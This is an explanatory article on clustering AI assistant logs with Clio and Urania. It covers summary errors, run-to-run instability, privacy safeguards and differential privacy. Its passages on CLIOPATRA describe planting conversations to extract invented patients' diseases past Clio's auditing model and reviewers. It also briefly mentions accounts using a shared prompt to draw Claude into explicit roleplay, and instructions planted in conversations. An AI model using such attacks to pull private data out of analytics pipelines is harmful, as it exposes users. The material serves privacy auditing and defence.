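Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may invent details in a summary, misread slang or miss sarcasm. Every later step relies on the summary, so an error can put a conversation in the wrong cluster unnoticed. In the manual review, 93 of 100 randomly chosen conversations had accurate summaries. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 70,000 inaccurate summaries, far more than the 4,000 landlord letters. Scattered errors do little damage to any one cluster, but if the model keeps making the same mistake, the errors could form a cluster that looks like a real use.

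The main fault the reviewers found was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects sometimes left out some of the user's requests. A conversation in which someone fixes a script, plans a holiday and then has a letter to the landlord checked may be counted only as programming. An analyst can test for this by extracting a facet from each request and seeing whether new clusters appear.

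The most direct way to check a summary or label is to have people read the original conversation, but this raises a privacy problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes one way round it. To validate the model's labels in a study of emotional conversations with Claude, the company used conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Three raters labelled 11 of them separately, settled their disagreements, and then labelled 100 on their own.

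The raters agreed with Claude 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was mainly for producing content, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. These are good results for subjective labels, but raw agreement can overstate a model's accuracy when one answer is much more common. If Claude had pushed back in only 10 of the 100 conversations, a model that always answered "no" would agree with the raters 90% of the time. Evaluators should also report agreement on the rarer answer. People who send feedback may also have unusual conversations, so high agreement on them may not carry over to the rest of the log.

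Early trials on WildChat led Anthropic to change the categories. It merged psychotherapy with counselling because the two overlapped, and it let a conversation belong to several categories because users mixed subjects. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also counted as personal advice. K-means puts each conversation in only one cluster, so cluster counts would have missed much of this overlap.

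Anthropic then used Clio to look for conversations that its categories did not cover. Of the conversations that Claude judged emotionally significant, 14% fit none of the six categories. Clustering showed that these were often about medical information, dream interpretation or poetry, which the researchers had meant to exclude. An evaluator could check a test suite the same way, by clustering the conversations that fit none of the suite's categories.

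Overly broad labels are easier to spot than bad summaries, because they join unrelated subjects or would fit half the log, as with the geopolitics questions. Labels were also a little less accurate for conversations flagged as potentially harmful, usually because they described the harm too generally. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a model read 10 conversations from every cluster and judged whether they belonged together and whether the label described them. The researchers relabelled or flagged the clusters that failed, and reviewed all the final labels by hand. Ten conversations are enough to expose a muddled cluster, but they will probably miss a small subtopic. If landlord letters make up 4% of a cluster, there is about a 66% chance that the sample will include none. Clustering a broad group again on its own is more likely to separate a small subtopic.

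Duplicate clusters make a use look rarer than it is. Clio does not guarantee that its clusters are distinct, so the 4,000 letters could end up as 1,500 under "Review tenants' complaints", 1,400 under "Edit letters about home repairs" and 1,100 under "Improve formal dispute letters". Each may look too small to justify a test, or fall below the minimum cluster size. Comparing the embeddings of the titles identifies likely duplicates for someone to read. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) uses a language model to split and merge clusters, with a separate prompt for each task.

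K-means also puts outliers in a cluster, because it assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, however far away that is. An analyst can look for outliers by listing the conversations farthest from their cluster's centre and reading their summaries. Other algorithms leave outliers unassigned, but then a rare use can go unnoticed among the unassigned conversations. There may be no setting that avoids both problems. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that the default settings of LLooM, a tool that groups texts with the help of a language model, produced either too much noise or clusters that were too broad.

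*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* moved conversations from muddled clusters into a well-defined topic only when they were similar enough to it. The final topics covered 91–95% of conversations in each country. That is enough for a study of common uses, but someone looking for untested categories should also examine the remaining 5–9%, where anything unfamiliar is likely to be.

### Results that change from run to run

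A cluster may also depend on *k*, the random starting centres or the wording of a prompt. Researchers often measure this by comparing two runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often the runs agree about whether a pair of items belongs together. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

*TriTopic* (2026) found that agreement between runs of standard topic-clustering software is often only about 0.72. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) reports a similar average, 0.741, for ten k-means runs with different starting centres and 21 clusters. Agreement was lower in *AgentGrad* (2026), where a language model grouped the same items five times and scored 0.515 for one benchmark and 0.412 for another. The data differ too much for a strict comparison, but *How Well Do LLMs Generate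 Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) found a similar pattern. On one small software-engineering dataset, a method based on embeddings generally varied less over five runs than one that relied more on model calls. Clio's use of k-means for its base clusters therefore seems sensible, although a model still produces its summaries, titles and hierarchy.

Giving a language model all the records and asking for the main themes is much less reliable. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, put the same three questions about 100 customer-feedback records to eight leading models, up to ten times each. They measured *theme churn*, which is 0 when two answers contain the same themes and 1 when they have none in common. If two runs each list five themes and share two, the churn is 0.6. Each model's average churn was between 0.62 and 0.88.

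These values depend on how alike two theme names must be to count as a match. For Claude Fable 5, the steadiest model, churn in a later experiment ranged from 0.36 with loose matching to 0.81 with strict matching. The questions also asked for short lists, such as the top three complaints, so a theme near the cut-off could appear in one run and not the next even if the model interpreted the records in nearly the same way. Even so, an evaluator who ran such a prompt once could easily mistake a theme that appeared by chance for a discovery.

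Using a fixed set of themes removed most of the variation. With 1,000 records and Claude Opus 4.8, churn fell from 0.77 to 0.10 when the system used stored themes and had already assigned the records to them. Fixed themes help a developer see whether landlord letters are becoming more common. They are less suitable for finding new uses, because a request that fits none of them may be placed under the nearest one. Bagal and colleagues note that rebuilding the themes could make the results unstable again. A developer could cluster afresh to find candidate categories, then keep those categories fixed while counting them each month.

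Some instability comes from an ambiguous question. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) found stable clusters in repeated trials on most of its datasets, including LMSYS, but not on two. The insurance conversations in one could be grouped by the underwriting task or by the kind of business seeking cover, and the coding conversations in the other could be grouped by question or by programming language. In such cases, narrowing the facet question would probably help more than adding runs.

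There is some evidence that the choice of *k* matters less than this suggests. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) tested a version of k-means that uses model-written summaries as cluster centres. Setting *k* 10–20% too high or too low, or rewording the prompt, made little difference to accuracy. But those tests used datasets with a known number of categories. Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation in usage logs blend into one another, so a log has no correct *k*. *JE-IRT* (2025) found that clusters of benchmark questions were not sharply separated either, even though quality scores barely changed over ten random starts. It therefore makes sense to cluster a log at several quite different values of *k*, using small values to see the main uses and large ones to look for rare ones.

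An overall score can also hide the loss of a rare use. A cluster of 100,000 conversations contains about 625 times as many pairs as a cluster of 4,000, so the adjusted Rand index could stay high even if the landlord letters no longer formed a cluster. It is better to track the candidate cluster itself. Suppose the first run puts 4,000 conversations in it, and the closest match in the second run has 3,600, of which 3,200 are the same. Together the two clusters contain 4,400 different conversations, so the overlap is 3,200/4,400, or 73%. If the overlap stays that high over ten runs with different starting centres, the cluster is unlikely to depend on where the algorithm started.

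A cluster that appears in every run could still be wrong. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 collections of artificial documents from known topics and ran an older topic-finding method, latent Dirichlet allocation, 50 times on each. The topics it found generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. Clio works differently, but it could also repeat a mistake. If the summarising model always describes letters to landlords as letters to employers, every run will find the same wrong cluster. Rerunning k-means on the same summaries can't reveal that error, so before writing a test, the developer should have someone compare a few of the summaries with the original conversations.

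## Keeping users' private information out of the results

Comparing a summary with the original conversation means reading something a person wrote in private. A tenant's letter may contain their name, address and the rent they owe. Even a summary can identify someone, as "a teacher in a small village asks how to stop an eviction" probably would. A developer searching its logs for untested uses therefore has to control what its own analysts see as well as what it publishes.

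Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. They found it hard to give a system that writes free-text descriptions a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what results can reveal about one person. Instead, they built several imperfect safeguards into Clio, so that each might catch what the others missed.

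### Clio's four safeguards

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and other identifying details.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

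Clio counts accounts as well as conversations because one letting agent could send 500 letters, and a cluster of those letters would describe a single business. The original conversations stay in an environment that only a few authorised staff can access. Other analysts see only the clusters that remain after all four steps.

Several safeguards work best when they fail independently. Suppose the summaries let a private detail through 1.5% of the time, and the cluster descriptions repeat such a detail 2% of the time. If the two errors are unrelated, the detail reaches the analyst in 0.03% of cases. If both models miss the same kind of detail, such as a nickname known throughout one town, the rate could be close to 1.5%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that related failures remain a risk.

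To measure how much private information got through, they had a model score text on this scale:

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group | A request to improve the user's own résumé |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A request for a jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | Several thousand people | An email inviting family to visit Springfield, Ohio |
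| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for the difference between lists and sets in Python |

In an audit of 5,000 Claude conversations, about 10% of the originals scored 1 or 2, below the acceptable minimum of 3. After the first safeguard, about 1.5% of the summaries scored that low. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

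The scoring model is also imperfect. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 607 harmless cluster descriptions and 630 with fictional private details added, and it classified 98% correctly. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless summaries, it would flag about 100 in a set of 5,000 that contained no private details. The 1.5% figure is therefore good evidence that private details became rare, but it doesn't reliably measure their exact rate.

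Finding no bad descriptions also leaves some uncertainty about how often private details get through. Suppose the 5,000 conversations formed 100 clusters. If each description had a 3% chance of containing a private detail, all 100 would still be clean about 5% of the time. The fourth safeguard appears to use the same scale as the audit, so a detail that the model wrongly rates as harmless could get past both.

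### Harm to groups

Removing names doesn't protect people from a damaging statement about a group they belong to. Suppose a published cluster shows that speakers of one minority language often ask how to rent a flat without immigration papers. The cluster identifies no one, but a landlord who reads it may turn away anyone who speaks the language, including people who have never used the assistant. Tamkin and colleagues list such violations of *group privacy* among the remaining risks.

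A minimum cluster size doesn't prevent this harm, because a larger cluster only makes the claim about the group more believable. The 1–5 scale doesn't detect it either, since the description could refer to many people. In 2024 Clio did not support analysis by geography, which ruled out some harmful results but also meant that analysts couldn't use it to find out whether legal advice was worse in one country than another.

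According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company now treats a result as a privacy violation if it reveals something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation, but not if it describes a large population of anonymous users. The people who design and approve each study are responsible for any wider harm to groups. Some such line is necessary, because banning population-level findings would end most research on how people use AI. But it leaves large minorities dependent for protection on someone foreseeing how others might use a result.

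### What a minimum cluster size hides

Suppose Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, each from a different account. Letters to landlords make up 0.4% of the log, so a sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 400 of them, and Clio keeps their cluster. Now suppose the assistant states a legal deadline from the wrong country in one of every 40 letters. The sample then contains about 10 of these errors. Even if a well-chosen facet question groups all 10 together, Clio discards the cluster. The analyst learns that people want help with letters to landlords, but not that the assistant sometimes gets the deadlines wrong.

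For a failure with prevalence *p* and a minimum cluster size *m*, the number of conversations needed to expect *m* cases is:

**conversations needed = *m* / *p***

| The failure occurs once in | Expected cases in 100,000 conversations | Conversations needed to expect 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 50 million |

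Even these samples are too small for reliable discovery, because a sample expected to contain exactly 50 cases will contain fewer than 50 nearly half the time. To have a 95% chance of containing at least 50, a sample must be large enough that about 62 are expected, which means 620,000 conversations for the wrong deadlines.

The current version of the system merges some clusters that are too small to release. The wrong deadlines might then end up in a broader cluster called "Mistakes in official letters", but its description might not mention deadlines.

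A targeted sample can partly make up for the minimum. Of the 4,000 landlord letters in a million conversations, about 100 would involve the wrong deadline. But someone would first have to suspect that landlord letters were worth examining.

The instructions to omit private details also make the summaries less informative. Without place names, a summary can't show that the assistant applied English law to a Scottish tenancy. An evaluator would have to ask a question that needs no place name, such as whether the assistant assumed a country. Tamkin and colleagues also accept that Clio may miss important clusters about public figures or organisations. Someone testing for false claims about an election candidate, for instance, would want the candidate's name.

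The minimum doesn't always hide small numbers. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium, so readers can infer that the remaining user was highly frustrated. The company treats this as a violation only if it helps to expose a person, a small group or an organisation.

### Safety investigations

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to find people who break its rules. This version has no minimum cluster size and does not remove descriptions that contain private information. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company can link the results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see them.

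Besides the spam network, these investigations uncovered many accounts using the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit roleplay and, in a separate case, several accounts reselling access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff reviewed the suspicious cluster before Anthropic removed the accounts.

Without the minimum, ten related conversations can form a visible cluster, and staff can then open those conversations to find out what happened. Users are no longer anonymous to those staff and have to rely on Anthropic's access controls. They also risk being wrongly suspected. Because about 3% of conversations are placed in the wrong cluster, a suspicious cluster of 1,000 would contain about 30 that didn't belong there. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

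Even this version is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case, because it still looks for patterns across conversations. It also concentrates on misuse. If the assistant gives a tenant the wrong legal deadline, the tenant has broken no rule, so a safety investigation would have little reason to look for the failure. The same failure may be too rare to appear in a research run. Searching for rare model mistakes would need a separate process that restricts access as a safety investigation does but examines the assistant's behaviour.

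### Testing the safeguards for leaks

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how easily cluster descriptions can repeat private text. The test used 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics, about 60% of which contained planted "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. Software grouped the conversations with k-means and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Any canary that appeared word for word in a description counted as a leak.

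The planted canaries leaked in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96.2%). Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances leaked (2.8%), because each description quoted just a few conversations. With real private information, almost every description would have exposed someone, though most users would have been safe.

Mehta then discarded clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to delete text that looked like an identifier. The leaks fell to zero, which was almost inevitable because the software had patterns for deleting canary-like text. The software would have missed an identifying description in ordinary words, such as a developer's home town together with the date of a post about their start-up. The result also doesn't show how often Clio leaks, because Clio's models write summaries instead of quoting users.

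The defence cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32, but the remaining clusters contained about 93% of the canaries. Since Mehta had planted the canaries at random, the discarded clusters probably held only about 7% of the conversations. Although a report on common uses would lose little, evaluators searching for unfamiliar uses would lose many of their candidates.

CanaryBench tests for accidental leaks, while Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested what a determined attacker could learn in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). They built their own copy of Clio and ran it on public WildChat conversations, to which they added artificial medical conversations about 100 invented patients. They did not attack Anthropic's own system or any real user.

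The attacker was assumed to know the target's age, gender and one symptom, and to have a list of diseases the target might have. The attacker could open several accounts and add conversations to the collection Clio analysed. The attacker was also assumed to know the minimum cluster size and to be able to try out the models Clio used and read the finished descriptions. If only employees could read the descriptions, the attacker would need an employee's help.

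Against a version of Clio running on Qwen models, the attack recovered a disease from the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attacker did not always guess, but its guesses were right about 98% of the time. Anthropic had not designed Clio's prompts for Qwen models. With Claude models, the attack recovered the disease for 17 of the 100 patients and made no wrong guesses. A model guessing from age, gender and symptom alone would have been right for about four of those 17.

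These tests used only 1,000 WildChat conversations at a time. Annamalai and colleagues also tried larger collections, this time assuming the attacker knew five symptoms. With Claude models, the success rate fell from 26% for 1,000 conversations to 8% for 10,000 and 2% for 100,000. The researchers argue that privacy has to hold for everyone, so exposing even a few patients is a serious breach. That standard is reasonable, but 2% means two invented patients, too few to show that an attacker could always trust the answer.

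The attack recovered diseases from 163 clusters across the four families of models tested, and Clio's final safeguard, an auditing model, flagged none of the descriptions as private. It gave more than half of them the top score of 5, partly because they contained no names and because age and gender are common facts. The auditing model scored each description by itself, but the attacker could combine it with facts about the target. The 5,000-conversation audit has the same weakness, since its scores also came from a model reading each text in isolation.

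Annamalai and colleagues argue that an age and a disease count as private information even when no name appears, because Anthropic claims to protect more than names. They also recovered secret software access keys, which are private by any definition, from 56 of 100 artificial coding requests. However, those requests included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which made a leak more likely than in an ordinary conversation.

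### Opening the system to outside researchers

The three outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each used Clio, which Anthropic had renamed Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Anthropic then ran the studies on its own logs, and its staff reviewed every cluster description before sharing the results.

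According to Anthropic, the Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. People were most likely to bring Claude such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. This is a reason to test tasks like checking a letter to a landlord, even when they make up a small share of use.

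Nobody could read the private conversations to check the answers, so badly worded questions were hard to catch. Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. Anthropic also warns that a model asked to criticise every conversation will find something to criticise even when the assistant behaved well. An evaluator could mistake the resulting cluster for a common failure. Allowing the model to answer "nothing notable" reduces this risk.

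Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that showed how users got around Claude's safeguards. Those descriptions could have helped others do the same, but they would also have been especially useful to someone designing a test of the safeguards.

Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified none and found no violation of the company's privacy rules. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Many unrelated people used the project, so the link did not expose any particular person or organisation.

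Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will make rare failures harder to find. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, an analyst would need 500,000 conversations to expect enough cases for a minimum cluster size of 50, and 5 million for a minimum of 500.

### Which attackers an audit should assume

Anthropic and Annamalai et al. both assume an attacker who understands how the system works, can use capable AI models and has some outside information about the target. They disagree about whether an audit should also assume that the attacker can add conversations before the analysis.

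Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker would have to add conversations without knowing when to do it or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be in the random sample, end up in the right cluster and get past both the auditing model and human reviewers.

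The sampling argument is strong when the attacker wants information about one person. If a study samples one conversation in every 1,000, any particular conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out, whatever the attacker does. The protection weakens if the developer runs many studies. With 100 independent samples of that size, the chance that at least one includes the conversation is about 9.5%, although the attacker would have to keep adding conversations throughout.

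Human review is a less certain protection. Annamalai and colleagues tested a version of the attack designed to produce harmless-looking descriptions. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 26% for the original version. Only about 15% of the relevant descriptions contained the target's age, gender or symptoms. A reviewer might still have found the others suspicious, so a trial with real reviewers would be better evidence. The attack assumes that an attacker could open several accounts, which is realistic, since Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of automated accounts.

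The Imperial audit can't settle this disagreement. The specialists received finished clusters, so they couldn't add conversations to the sample. Their result is good evidence that someone reading that release would struggle to identify a user, but weak evidence about an attacker who prepares in advance. Anthropic could test that kind of attack by letting an outside team add invented patients and attack conversations to a real study, with the usual sampling and review.

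In *Research highlight*, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines criticises the original Clio paper for overlooking this kind of attack. He thinks developers should state which attackers they have considered and justify their claims of protection against them, as designers of encryption have to. Anthropic's 2026 document partly does this by explaining why the company excludes attackers who add conversations.

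Ted also accepts that Clio may not need differential privacy if the results stay inside the company, access is well controlled and the analysis uses only a sample. This exception would cover an internal team looking for ideas for new tests. The argument is weaker for the pilot, because Anthropic released those clusters to the public.

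## Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Clio's safeguards depend on models following instructions, which nobody can guarantee. Differential privacy relies on random noise instead. Suppose a developer deleted one tenant's conversation from the log and ran the analysis again. If the published results would almost certainly look the same, a reader can learn very little about that conversation from them.

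Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Let *D* be a log, *D′* the same log with one record added or removed, and *M* a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a log into results. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set of possible results *E*:

**Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ**

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] is the probability that the results from log *D* fall in the set *E*, such as all reports that mention eviction. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, limits how many times more likely a result can be with the record than without it. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit, such as 1 in 100,000. Lower values of both mean more privacy.

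Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a tenant's conversation is in the log. If δ is zero, seeing the results can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 51% for ε = 0.04, 73% for ε = 1 and more than 99.9999% for ε = 14. An attack may still fail when ε is large, but the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out its success.

### A noisy count

Suppose ten conversations in a log concern eviction. Someone who already knows about nine of them would learn from an exact count that there is a tenth. To prevent this, software can add a random whole number *z* to the count, choosing each value with this probability:

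**Pr[*z*] = (1 − e^−ε)/(1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|*z*|)**

With ε = 1, the noise is 0 about 46% of the time, and +1 or −1 about 17% of the time each. The software therefore publishes "10" about 46% of the time if the true count is 10, and about 17% of the time if it is 9. The first probability is e times the second, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

The noise is the same size whatever the count, so it matters far more for small clusters. This table assumes the developer publishes only clusters with a noisy count of at least 50.

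| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the noise at least 95% of the time | ±3 | ±15 | ±75 |
| Noisy count for a cluster of 4,000 | 3,997 to 4,003 | 3,985 to 4,015 | 3,925 to 4,075 |
| Noisy count for a cluster of 10 | 7 to 13 | −5 to 25 | −65 to 85 |
| Chance of publishing the cluster of 10 | Almost zero | 0.02% | 10% |
| Chance of publishing an empty cluster | Almost zero | 0.002% | 7% |

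At ε = 1, the noise barely distorts the count of 10, and the minimum of 50 hides the cluster. An evaluator who has already named a category could therefore get a useful count of ten cases. At ε = 0.04, the count is useless, and the software would publish about 70 out of 1,000 empty clusters.

### One conversation or one user

Urania, the Google system that Liu and colleagues describe, protects each conversation separately. A person with several conversations in the log gets a weaker guarantee because the conversations' epsilons add up. For a tenant with 20 conversations, ε = 0.04 becomes 0.8, which is still strong. But ε = 1 becomes 20, which means a result could be up to about 485 million times more likely with the tenant's conversations than without them.

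*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) protects whole users by scaling down each user's total contribution if it exceeds a limit *B*. With *B* = 5, a letting agent's 500 letters count as five, while a tenant's two letters still count as two. The noise then has to hide a contribution of five instead of one, so at ε = 1 it grows from about ±3 to about ±15. Protecting whole users therefore makes rare categories harder to see, although the cap also stops one busy account from creating a false trend.

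### How Urania works

Urania follows roughly the same order as Clio but limits the influence of each conversation at every stage that affects the results:

1. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and software computes an embedding of the summary. The published prompt tells the model to ignore conversations that are not in English, which an evaluator looking for gaps in English-language tests would have to change.
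2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. Each conversation joins the nearest centre, but Urania never publishes which conversations are in which cluster.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those below a minimum.
4. A model reads summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
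5. A model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each cluster from those keywords alone.

The keyword list could itself reveal private information, such as an unusual surname. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes three ways to find keywords. The first gives high scores to words that are frequent in one conversation but rare across the log. The second asks a model to suggest keywords for each conversation. The third starts from a list built from public data, for which Liu and colleagues used WildChat. In one variant of this method, a model can add words from the private conversations.

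Urania counts how many private conversations share a word, adds noise to the count, and accepts the word only if the noisy count is high enough. With ε = 1, δ = 1 in 100,000 and five words per conversation, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives a threshold of 55 conversations. "Landlord" would easily pass if it came from 4,000 conversations, but a word from only ten would almost never pass. When a model suggests the keywords, several thousand may pass, and another model call then cuts them to about 200, so even "landlord" could be dropped.

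The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts, plus more for creating a private keyword list. Counting keywords in every cluster uses no more epsilon than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster.

Writing the descriptions uses none of the privacy budget. The model receives only the released keywords, so the privacy limit on the keywords also covers anything it writes from them. This is the *post-processing* property of differential privacy, and it holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. An attacker can still plant instructions in a conversation, but they can change only that conversation's contribution, which the noise is meant to hide.

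The privacy guarantee doesn't ensure that the description is accurate. From the keywords "landlord", "letter" and "deadline", a model might write that tenants often miss deadlines, when the assistant had been getting the deadlines wrong. Razeghi's system compares the concepts, numbers and rankings in a summary with the released data and rejects any that don't match. This check would catch an invented percentage, but not a mistake in how the system had classified the conversations.

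### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared it with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Clio without a formal privacy guarantee. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. They treated the topics in Simple-Clio's summaries as correct and measured how many Urania also found. A model also judged which system's summary better described a conversation. The totals below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

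| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics found | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, Urania found 91% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the noise. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with very weak privacy protection to 300 with strong protection. The private clustering found fewer usable centres, and some were so badly placed that no conversations were assigned to them. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, but rare ones seem the most likely to have been lost.

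Topic coverage also depended on the keyword list. At the low-privacy setting, it was 59% with keywords suggested by a model, 51% with the public list and about 45% with the other two methods.

Knop and Liu suggest that the judge often preferred Urania because frequent keywords produce more concise and focused summaries. But the preference scores hardly changed as most topics disappeared, so they are of little use to someone looking for untested categories. When a model rated the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

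Some of Urania's labels would mislead an evaluator. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Simple-Clio's label was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. Liu and colleagues expect human judges to notice such losses more than their model did.

Noise in the keyword counts can ruin the description of a small cluster even if the cluster survives. One conversation can affect five keyword counts, so at the high-privacy setting each count gets the noise for ε = 0.2. Suppose all ten conversations in a cluster produce the keyword "deadline". Noise alone would give about 12 of the other 199 keywords a count of 11 or more, so the description would be mostly about them. In the cluster of 4,000 letters, "landlord" might appear in 400 of 500 sampled conversations,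 so the same noise would do no harm. At the low-privacy setting, "deadline" would probably come first even in the small cluster.

Newer systems may lose less. *CALLIOPE* (2026) does not use embeddings. *SHIP* (2026) compares several private methods, partly by measuring how many true statements about the data their results support. That measure should reveal missing topics better than asking a judge which summary they prefer.

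### Testing Urania for leaks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the results reveal that a particular conversation was in the data. They used 99 ordinary artificial conversations and one sensitive medical conversation, which they included in half of 200 runs. A simple detector searched for a published summary similar to the medical conversation. They scored the detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a run with the medical conversation above a run without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

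The AUC was 0.53 for Urania, at ε = 21, and 0.58 for the non-private system. Knop and Liu take this as evidence of significantly stronger protection. But with 100 runs of each kind, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The detector also hardly worked against the non-private system, so it is a weak test of Urania.

Annamalai and colleagues tried a stronger attack, using the planted conversations that had extracted diseases from their copy of Clio. They built a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of possible diseases, which favoured the attacker. With Claude models, the attacker's confident guesses were right 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could not trust it. But with Qwen models, the confident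 guesses were still always right at ε = 50. These values of ε are too large to give any useful mathematical guarantee of protection, and the researchers used them mainly for comparison with Clio's informal checks.

### Urania on a much larger log

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026. All their published statistics together have an epsilon of at most 0.04 per conversation, far stricter than any setting in the original experiments. They still obtained roughly 800 clusters, some very specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Visualizing Complex Organic Chemistry Structures and Reactions".

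Random sampling probably helps to explain how they got so much detail at such a low epsilon. If an analysis includes each conversation with probability *q*, and has an epsilon of ε₀ for the conversations it includes, the epsilon for the whole log is:

**ε = ln(1 + *q* × (e^ε₀ − 1))**

For example, sampling one conversation in 1,000 with ε₀ = 3.7 gives an overall epsilon of about 0.04. The sample needs only a little noise because any given conversation probably isn't in it. This works only if nobody outside the system knows which conversations it sampled. A very large log also supplies enough examples of fairly unusual uses for them to be detectable despite the noise and to meet the study's minimum cluster size of 50.

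The study measured 21 yes-or-no features, including whether people discarded an image and started again with nearly the same request. This happened in 21.2% of conversations from Cambodia, the highest rate reported. These restarts could indicate failures, but the researchers never looked at the images, so they couldn't say what had gone wrong. They also couldn't read conversations to check the model's labels, and they describe the results as directional rather than precise.

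### Keeping raw data inside sealed hardware

Urania limits what the published results reveal, but the company still holds the conversations and has to control who reads them. Google's Provably Private Insights is designed to keep the raw data even from Google. It uses *trusted execution environments*, parts of a computer that encrypt a program's memory so that even the computer's operator cannot normally read it. An outsider can also verify which program they are running.

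Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the system. Google uses it for Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on Pixel phones:

1. If a user has turned on "Improve for everyone", the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it.
2. Before uploading, the phone checks that the service holding the decryption keys runs published code in sealed hardware. It also checks that a public log contains the policy.
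3. The service gives the key only to the programs the policy allows, which also run in sealed hardware.
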